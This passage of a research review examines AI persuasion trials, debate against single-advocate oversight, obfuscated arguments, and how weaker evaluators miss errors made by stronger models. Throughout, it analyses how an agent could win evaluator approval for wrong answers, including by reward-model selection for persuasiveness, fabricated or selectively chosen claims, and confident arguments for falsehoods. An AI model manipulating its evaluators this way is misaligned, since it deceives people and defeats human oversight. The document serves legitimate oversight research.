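Several of the same researchers later ran a trial that used conversations instead of a single message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular side. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

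GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 points further. In the smaller studies reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that interaction was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

This time the measure of size was the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. For example, Llama3-8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B, but training it took about twice as much computation because its developer used nearly four times as much text.

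Across all the models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Developers post-train their models in different ways, which can hide or exaggerate the effect of size, so the researchers gave a group of open models identical post-training. Among these, the slope was 1.83 points. Among models that developers had post-trained themselves, it was 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes zero and both of the other slopes, so the result does not establish whether size affects persuasion in this group. Still, the slope was reliably lower among the developers' own models than among the uniformly trained ones.

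Two versions of GPT-4o illustrate how much post-training can matter. They are thought to be the same size, and OpenAI released them seven months apart with different post-training. In a direct comparison, the version of March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the version of August 2024. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, getting that improvement from size alone would take about 160 times the compute. The newer version also beat Grok 3 by 2.7 points, although the researchers' estimates give Grok 3 about twelve times as much compute. (This was a month before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users.)

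### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They first fine-tuned open models to imitate successful dialogues from an earlier experiment, but this had no significant effect.

The reward model worked better. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the agent drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the open models' effect by 2.32 points, from 7.3 without it. According to the study's preprint, the smallest of them, Llama3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

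This is the part of the trial most like training on approval. It let a small agent catch up with a far larger one without any change to the small agent's parameters or knowledge.

A smaller trial had nearly the opposite result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) post-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama in three stages and tested texts from each stage in a trial with 835 US participants, including groups who read neutral texts or texts by GPT-4. The first stage used conspiracy websites, because the original model refused to write persuasively. The second used persuasive arguments. The third was preference optimization on pairs of arguments for the same claim, which taught the model to favour the one that had changed people's minds more. The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the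 first, but the third had no detectable further effect.

Imitating good arguments worked in this trial but not in the larger one, while learning from people's reactions worked only in the larger one. The models' starting points may explain part of this difference. Imitation should help most when a model argues badly, as one just trained on conspiracy websites probably does. The preference pairs also came from the same collection as the arguments in the second stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. But this trial deserves less weight than the larger one. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister it, and they found that GPT-4's personalized arguments moved people no more than neutral texts, which is hard to reconcile with the other trials.

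### Newer models and human experts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models from four developers in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about raising the minimum wage or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. The researchers counted the share of people who took the side the model argued for, so their figures cannot be compared with the shifts in average agreement above.

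In the first experiment, in August 2025, conversations with a model raised support for in-state tuition by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was about 14 points. A technical fault had left the advertisement video for that issue blank, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate an advertisement's effect at about 6 points. The comparison favours the models in one respect, because an advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds while a typical conversation ran to seven turns.

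Persuasiveness also varied by developer. In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, though the margins of error overlap. Neither experiment compared older and newer models from the same developer, so they cannot establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The ranking does not support that conclusion either, since Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four even though xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

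A trial that ran into May 2026 included even newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with human persuaders on 10 UK policy issues. The models moved opinion by about 14 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions.

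The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and competed for cash prizes. They then received about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, their persuasive effect was 9.7 points, not a significant improvement.

This trial does not estimate how persuasion changes with model size. Its 14 points are also not evidence of an upward trend since the *Science* trial, because the two trials used different issues, control groups and instructions to the models.

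### Many claims, some of them false

The most persuasive conversations tended to contain many checkable claims. In the *Science* trial, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it only to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people have worried about, added only 0.43 points. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion.

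A model can produce such claims much faster than a person can. In the contest with the debaters, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Much of their advantage therefore seems to have come from volume. This fits Wang and Huang's assumption that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. It also suggests that limiting how much an agent may write would be a fairly easy defence.

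Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to supply facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Across the 4,790 conversations they analyzed, heavier use of named sources and numbers was not associated with greater attitude change. They rated how prominent such evidence was instead of counting claims, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other, but they do make it doubtful that information explains everything.

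When models made more claims, they usually made more errors. In the *Science* trial, an AI fact-checker that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims accurate when the model was told to supply facts and 78% under other instructions. The table compares the main changes in persuasion with the changes in accuracy.

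| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that are accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | +1.83 | Higher |
| Reward model chooses the replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive dialogues, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to fabricate, Llama3.1-405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

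With post-training held constant, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. When the reward model selected replies for their effect on people, persuasion rose and accuracy fell. How an agent becomes more persuasive may therefore matter more than how persuasive it becomes. Scale alone looks relatively benign in these data, but the models developers release differ in more than scale. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about as often as the researchers' own version of Llama3.1-8B.

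These results do not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. To test that, the researchers told Llama3.1-405B to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the usual instruction to supply facts (last row). But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak and leaves open what effect many more falsehoods would have.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government institute that led the study, suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and start using less reliable material. If so, the errors would be a side effect of making so many claims.

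Even if false claims are only a by-product, they may not make an agent less persuasive. In the trial with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If that association is causal, training that rewards an agent for changing minds gives it no incentive to check a claim before making it.

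The number of falsehoods can grow quickly as a result. In the *Science* trial, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, personalization and post-training. The number of claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 in the average condition to 22.5, and the inaccurate share from 16% to 30%, so the number of false claims per conversation would rise from about one to nearly seven.

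### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Some theories of communication imply hard limits on how far anyone can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite, among other works, *Not Born Yesterday*, in which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests. He says they compare what they hear with what they already believe and with what they know about the speaker. If he is right, better arguments should eventually stop making much difference, even if a more capable system produces them.

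In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They also point out that people in tests of AI persuasion often lose little or nothing by being persuaded.

The trial with human experts is the best available test of this prediction, and its results do not refute it. Besides changing attitudes, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. Claude clearly won, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's interests, and Hackenburg and colleagues call the stakes low.

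The follow-up, five to ten months after the political conversations, also supports the sceptics. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A common objection to the claim that persuasion has a ceiling is that compute is not the same as capability. Parameters and training compute describe a model before post-training, but much of the progress since 2024 has come from post-training and from letting models reason at length before they answer. Neither changes a model's position on the horizontal axis of these curves. The two versions of GPT-4o share a position on that axis, yet their persuasion scores differ by 3.50 points. This is a good reason not to read the curves as forecasts. It does not show that persuasion keeps rising with capability, and Grok 4's last place suggests that it might not. None of these trials plots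 persuasion against test scores, which would measure the capability gap more directly.

A ceiling on the effect of single messages may not apply to conversations, where a model can answer objections. Conversations do have larger effects, but there is little evidence that they benefit more from scale. Persuasion rose by 1.83 points with each tenfold increase in compute for conversations, and by 2.9 points with each tenfold increase in parameters for single messages. If a developer increases parameters and training text together, ten times the compute allows only about three times the parameters. Single messages would then gain about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the gain for conversations.

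The best-supported reply is that post-training raises the whole curve. Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling for single messages from ordinary models at about 12 points. In the *Science* trial, they estimated that combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at first. The average conversation in that trial moved opinion by 9.4 points, well short of any hard psychological limit that may exist.

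The case for a ceiling on persuasion is therefore reasonable for one short message from a model not trained to persuade, but much weaker for anything else.

### From political attitudes to approval

The most important difference between an evaluator judging a program or a proof and a voter discussing immigration is that the program or proof can be wrong. Most of the questions in these trials have no agreed right answer, so nobody can say whether a person who changed their mind made a mistake. Someone who hears 37 claims, most of them true, may well end up better informed. The effect of a conversation therefore mixes honest persuasion with manipulation, and fact-checking the claims only partly separates the two.

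A shift in average agreement is also a poor guide to how many verdicts change. Suppose an evaluator approves any answer she thinks is at least 50% likely to be right, and a fluent defence of an answer adds 10 percentage points to her confidence in it. If she would otherwise have given every wrong answer a 45% chance of being right, such defences raise her false acceptance rate from zero to 100%, but if she would have given each a 20% chance, the rate stays at zero.

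Evaluators could be harder to persuade than voters because they can often run a test or look something up, which few people can do for the effects of a minimum wage in the middle of a conversation. But they could also be easier to persuade, because voters come with opinions they have held for years, while someone reviewing an unfamiliar program may have no view until the agent supplies one. The trial with the debaters slightly supports the second possibility, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

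Results from politics may not carry over even to other kinds of advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The model's influence differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries. How often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how successful it was. Counting suspicious phrases in an agent's output would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring what the evaluator does.

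Several limits on political persuasion matter less when an AI agent is persuading an evaluator to approve its output. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey, but reading an agent's output is an evaluator's job. The effects of political persuasion fade within months, but an evaluator only has to stay persuaded until they give the verdict used in training. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about self-interest is also less of a safeguard, because a paid rater usually loses nothing by approving a wrong answer.

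People's failure to notice false claims seems most likely to carry over to evaluators, because they too must often judge more statements than they have time to check. But the participants in these trials were not told to look for errors and earned nothing for finding them. To measure how well people do when accuracy is their task, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

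## Trials in which models argue for right and wrong answers

Researchers can choose questions whose answers they know and have the same model argue for the right answer to some people and for the wrong answer to others. If truth limits what persuasion can achieve, the model should do better when arguing for right answers, and extra skill at persuasion should help it mainly in those cases.

### A quiz with a persuader

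Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Most took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and the others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random for each question. Quiz-takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz-taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

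People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised it to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%.

Persuasion did not add to the advantage that right answers already had. Quiz-takers working alone preferred right answers to wrong ones by 40.4 percentage points, because many knew or guessed the right answer. The gap was the same with human persuaders and slightly smaller, at 37.5 points, with Claude. People chose the answer Claude argued for 82.4% of the time when it was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong.

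The same is true when comparing odds, which account for right answers having less room to gain. Without a persuader, the odds of a right answer were about 2.4 to 1. Claude's truthful arguments roughly doubled them, to 4.7 to 1, and its deceptive arguments roughly halved them, to 1.2 to 1.

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a somewhat different set of questions, truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 17.5. Liu and colleagues also looked for features of the chats that might explain why Claude did better than people. Only Claude's heavier use of words such as "completely" and "totally" held up when they tested several features together, and an agent can use such words to argue for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

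### Into and out of conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

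The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The second experiment, with ordinary GPT-4o, gave similar results. Arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average, but it produced more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

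In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It argued against the theories about as well as before, but its effect when arguing for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it was without the instruction.

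This is better evidence that false claims help persuasion than the fabrication test in the political trials, which barely changed how many false claims the model made. Here the share of clearly false claims in arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. But the instruction may have changed more than the accuracy of the claims, and some of the effect remained despite it. The model could still choose suggestive facts and leave out their context, and an evaluator who checked its claims one at a time would find little wrong.

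The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models promoted them effectively. The table shows how far each persuader moved people towards the answer or belief it argued for.

| Persuader | Arguing for the truth (points) | Arguing for a falsehood (points) | Advantage of truth |
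|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: paid people | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Quiz: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 | −2.9 |
| Quiz: DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 17.5 | −9.2 |
| Conspiracies: GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Conspiracies: ordinary GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 |
| Conspiracies: GPT-4o told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 |
| Conspiracies: Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
| Conspiracies: Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 |
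| Conspiracies: Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |

The last column shows that models arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage, except when they were instructed to be accurate. The models that made up the most claims were not the most persuasive either. When the models argued for a theory, 89% of Gemini's claims and 41% of Claude's were false, yet Claude changed people's views more.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. After talking to Claude, the share who would post in favour of their theory rose by only 8.8 points, while arguments against the theories, across all four models, cut that share by 23.9 points. An evaluator who has to defend a verdict to others might be similarly cautious, but nobody tested this.

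### When the truth has an advantage

If a true answer is more persuasive only because of what the listener already knows, its advantage should grow with the listener's confidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or, in one experiment, another participant.

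When the models disagreed with a participant, they persuaded the participant 81% of the time when arguing for right answers and 71% of the time when arguing for wrong ones. The gap was about 1 percentage point for participants who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. But participants were that confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

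Human advisers won 65% of the time when arguing for right answers and 33% when arguing for wrong ones, while GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. The human gap is about twice as large, but the two gaps do not differ significantly. People did worst when defending a wrong answer they had rejected themselves, winning only 26% of the time. GPT-5 seems to have had less trouble arguing for wrong answers, so a more capable persuader may benefit less from being right.

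People were also bad at learning whom to distrust. In one experiment, the adviser argued only for wrong answers in four conversations, then tried to talk people out of a right answer they held with about 95% confidence. It succeeded 21% of the time when people had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, and 48% when they had not. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been right in the earlier conversations did no better, succeeding 38% of the time. This is a problem for oversight because human evaluators often judge work for which nobody can tell them the right answer.

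The quiz results are slightly more encouraging, because people who had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). They may have become warier because they had money at stake and ten questions to learn from.

### One advocate or two

In all these trials, people heard only one side, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. A single advocate argues for an answer, and a less able judge may ask questions before deciding. In debate, two equally able advocates argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise very capable AI.

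*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. The advocates could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and in consultancy the advocate argued for each equally often. Both debate and consultancy ran for three rounds, with the same total word limit.

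| Judge | Accuracy without help | With one advocate | With two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive. An advocate wrote up to 32 drafts, and a second model picked the one it rated most likely to convince the judge. The second model had no information about which answer was right, so this was a small-scale version of optimizing for approval. The judge's accuracy fell as single advocates became more persuasive, but rose as both sides in a debate did.

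### Why persuasiveness has opposite effects

Start with the single advocate, and let *t* and *f* again be the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. If the advocate argues for each equally often, the judge's accuracy is

(*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

Suppose that *t* is 90% and *f* is 40%, so accuracy is 75%. A more persuasive advocate raises both rates, but *t* can rise by only 10 points, while *f* can rise by 60. If they rise to 95% and 70%, the judge agrees with the advocate more often, but accuracy falls to 62.5%. If both reach 100%, the judge accepts every answer and is right half the time.

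Accuracy falls only if *f* rises by more points than *t*. In the experiment *f* did rise more, and Khan and colleagues suggest this was because RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so optimization had more to improve in the wrong arguments. The judge cannot correct for this, because both kinds of advocate now produce polished arguments. Nobody in the exchange has a reason to point out what the advocate left out. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2023 study by Michael et al. in which many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

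In a debate, the judge compares two arguments. Let *d* be the Elo rating of the side with the right answer minus that of the side with the wrong answer. The chance that the judge picks the right answer is then

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The judge is right 64% of the time when the difference, *d*, is 100 points, and 76% of the time when it is 200. If both sides become 100 points more persuasive, *d* and accuracy stay the same. Accuracy rises only if persuasive skill adds more to the right side than to the wrong side.

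In the story experiment, the right side had an advantage for almost every debater, and the advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. This is probably because the story contained more evidence for the right answer, and skill at finding and explaining evidence helps the side that has the evidence more. An opponent can also expose an omission that a judge working alone would miss. But the formula doesn't guarantee this result. If extra skill helped the wrong side more, better debaters would make the judge less accurate.

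### Other tasks and better judges

Hiding the story from the judge may explain much of the result. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the advocate and four models as judges. On some tasks, only the advocates could see a source text. On others, such as mathematics and logic, the judges had the same information as the advocates but were less able.

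Debate beat consultancy on tasks with and without a hidden text. With a hidden text, it usually also beat letting the judge answer alone, though not for the weakest judge. Without one, the benefit over the judge alone was small or absent, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after a debate between copies of itself than on its own. More persuasive debaters again made the judge more accurate when there was a hidden text, but the effect was smaller than in the story experiment, and there was no clear trend without a hidden text. Khan and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with persuasiveness is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the agent's advantage is its ability to reason.

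Consultancy as these studies first set it up is also an unfairly weak baseline, because the advocate, unlike a real agent, is wrong half the time by design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions this kind of criticism, along with a proposal to measure how strongly an oversight method rewards telling the truth over deceiving. Kenton and colleagues partly addressed the problem by examining cases where the advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the kind of task.

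The single-advocate setup still performed badly, because the judge was about equally convinced whether the advocate had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In the terms used earlier, *t* and *f* were nearly equal, so the share of approval that went to wrong answers was close to the share of answers that were wrong, which was 12% to 29%. When the advocate had an opponent, the judge was somewhat less likely to accept right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones.

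*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured false acceptance with newer models. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged. Neither side had to defend something it believed was false. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic cut false acceptance by 7 to 10 points without much change in how often the judge rejected correct solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

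Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of only noting the disagreement. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, but these conditions would explain the mixed results elsewhere. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so the back-and-forth may matter less than having an independent second opinion.

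More able judges benefit more from debate. In the story experiment, stronger judges were more accurate than weaker ones after debates, but their advantage was much smaller after hearing a single advocate (consultancy). Taking the majority verdict of several runs of the same judge cut its errors by 19% in debate but slightly raised them in consultancy. Majority voting removes random mistakes, but a judge who is misled by an argument in one run will tend to be misled by it in the others.

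People seem to benefit more from debate than weaker models do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one advocate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single advocate did not improve it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance.

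Most of these studies prompted models to argue but did not train them to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges also became more accurate when debaters were trained to win. But Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells et al. in which debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A capability gap still affects debate. Elasky and colleagues report that Engels et al. studied four oversight games and that debate worked best, but success in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

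### Verified quotations

Khan and colleagues gave their advocates a tool that marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story, and told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without quotations, the judge's accuracy fell in both arrangements, because an advocate arguing for the wrong answer could invent passages and the judge couldn't tell they were invented.

Accuracy was highest when advocates could present only quotations, so their own arguments helped the wrong side more than the right side. Advocates can use arguments to explain away awkward passages, and most of the skill of persuasion lies in writing them. Khan and colleagues still included arguments in their main experiments because these are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

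Verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the text, so an advocate can still pick a misleading passage, much as GPT-4o picked suggestive facts when it had to be accurate about conspiracy theories. An opponent can respond by quoting the next sentence, so verification and debate complement each other. For a program, running it on a chosen input can play the same role as a quotation, but it is harder to think of an equivalent for a business plan.

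### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate depends on the honest side being able to show the judge what is wrong with a false argument. The main theoretical objection is that an advocate can build an argument whose flaw takes too much work to find. Barnes, an AI safety researcher, called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the general form, in which an advocate breaks a question into many smaller claims. Exactly one claim is false, and finding it would take more computation than either side has.

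Suppose, for example, that *x* is the product of two large primes and an advocate claims that *x* is prime. The advocate divides the numbers from 2 to √*x* into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor of *x*. One of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. The opponent can use a fast test to learn that *x* is not prime, so it knows that the argument fails somewhere. But if it could find the false claim, it could split that range and repeat the search until it had factored *x*, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on ordinary computers. If the judge asks where the flaw is, the opponent can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

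In this example, the opponent could show the judge the fast test. Most hard questions have no such test, and the opponent has only a well-founded suspicion of a flaw. The judge cannot solve the problem by rejecting every 1,000-step argument, because some long arguments are sound, and their advocates would then lose to anyone who claimed there was a flaw somewhere.

The paper responds by having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the flaw. In the factoring case, the opponent can give every claim a probability of 99.9%. The advocate could challenge the estimate for the false claim, but does not know which claim that is either. 1,000 independent claims, each 99.9% likely to be true, have only a 37% chance of all being true, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

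Under this procedure, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided that the honest argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not change when the estimates are slightly off. Even a sound proof is not stable if an error in any one of its 1,000 steps would make it fail, and some true answers may have only arguments like this to support them.

Another reply is that current debaters do not seem to be hiding flaws in their arguments. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the usual cause was a weak case for the right answer, often with badly chosen quotations. That is reassuring about the models of 2024 but is weak evidence about much more capable ones, since hiding a flaw takes skill.

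### What an agent gains by arguing for a wrong answer

How these trials bear on the gain from manipulation depends on whether the agent knows the right answer.

An agent that knows the answer to a question can argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. In the quiz, Claude won 82.4% of the time with right answers and 44.9% with wrong ones, so lying would have lowered its win rate by 37.5 percentage points on average. Training on those verdicts would favour honesty on questions the agent can answer.

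When truth and falsehood are equally easy to argue for, an agent that wants agreement does better by arguing for whatever the evaluator already leans towards. In the first conspiracy experiment, people began at about 55 on the belief scale, leaning slightly towards the theory. Arguments for the theory raised their belief to about 69, while arguments against it lowered their belief to about 43, which corresponds to 57 for agreement with the truth. An agent that wanted agreement would therefore have done about 12 points better by promoting the theory, even though its arguments worked about equally well in both directions.

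An agent that does not know the right answer cannot use the advantage of arguing for the truth. Its gain from persuasion then depends on how much more approval a confident wrong answer earns than an admission of doubt. None of these trials included an adviser who admitted doubt. The nearest comparison is with people who had no adviser, who got 29.8% of their quiz answers wrong. Claude's arguments raised that error rate by 15.1 percentage points, and human persuaders raised it by 7.8. The gain from sounding confident instead of admitting doubt is probably smaller, since some people would also follow an adviser who gave the same wrong answer and said it was a guess.

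By this rough measure, the more persuasive adviser gained about twice as much as the other on questions where it had no right answer to offer. The penalty for lying on the remaining questions was similar for both (37.5 points for Claude and 40.4 for people). This comparison covers only one model and one group of people, so it cannot establish a trend.

A good critic reduces the gain from persuasion where it is largest. In the three successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points. A reduction like this lowers approval of confident wrong answers and leaves approval of right answers about the same. But the critic has to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. It may not be better on problems that neither the agent nor the critic can solve, where the agent has the most to gain from a convincing mistake.

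## Experiments pairing strong agents with weaker evaluators

In most of those trials, researchers chose which answer a model would defend, whereas in ordinary use an agent gives its own answer and nobody knows in advance whether it is right. To test whether an agent's own mistakes become harder to catch as it improves, researchers have to vary the agent's ability, and preferably the evaluator's too.

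In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared early and later models from several families. The early models often avoided questions, while larger models with more post-training gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often. People checking these answers frequently overlooked the errors on difficult questions. Recruiting people at a dozen known levels of ability is hard, so several later studies used models as evaluators and paired every agent with every evaluator.

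### Honest mistakes that become harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by an unrelated team, is the clearest of these. It covers 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each serving as both agent and evaluator. The problems come from 12 benchmarks and include 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 that test knowledge and 901 that test reasoning in ordinary language. The evaluator saw the problem and the agent's full solution but not the right answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

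One evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly all the evaluators accepted a larger share of wrong solutions as the agents became stronger. They accepted most correct solutions whoever wrote them, and only slightly more as the agents improved.

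Zhou and colleagues compared agents only on problems that all 15 models got wrong at least once, since a strong agent's mistakes might otherwise pass more often simply because they occur on harder problems. They also found that evaluators rejected wrong solutions at rates that showed no clear trend with difficulty, so a somewhat harder mix of problems would not explain such a large drop.

A better explanation is that strong and weak models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves or get a sum wrong, and an evaluator can notice these errors without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for contradictions and basic slips in wrong solutions, it found fewer in those from stronger agents.

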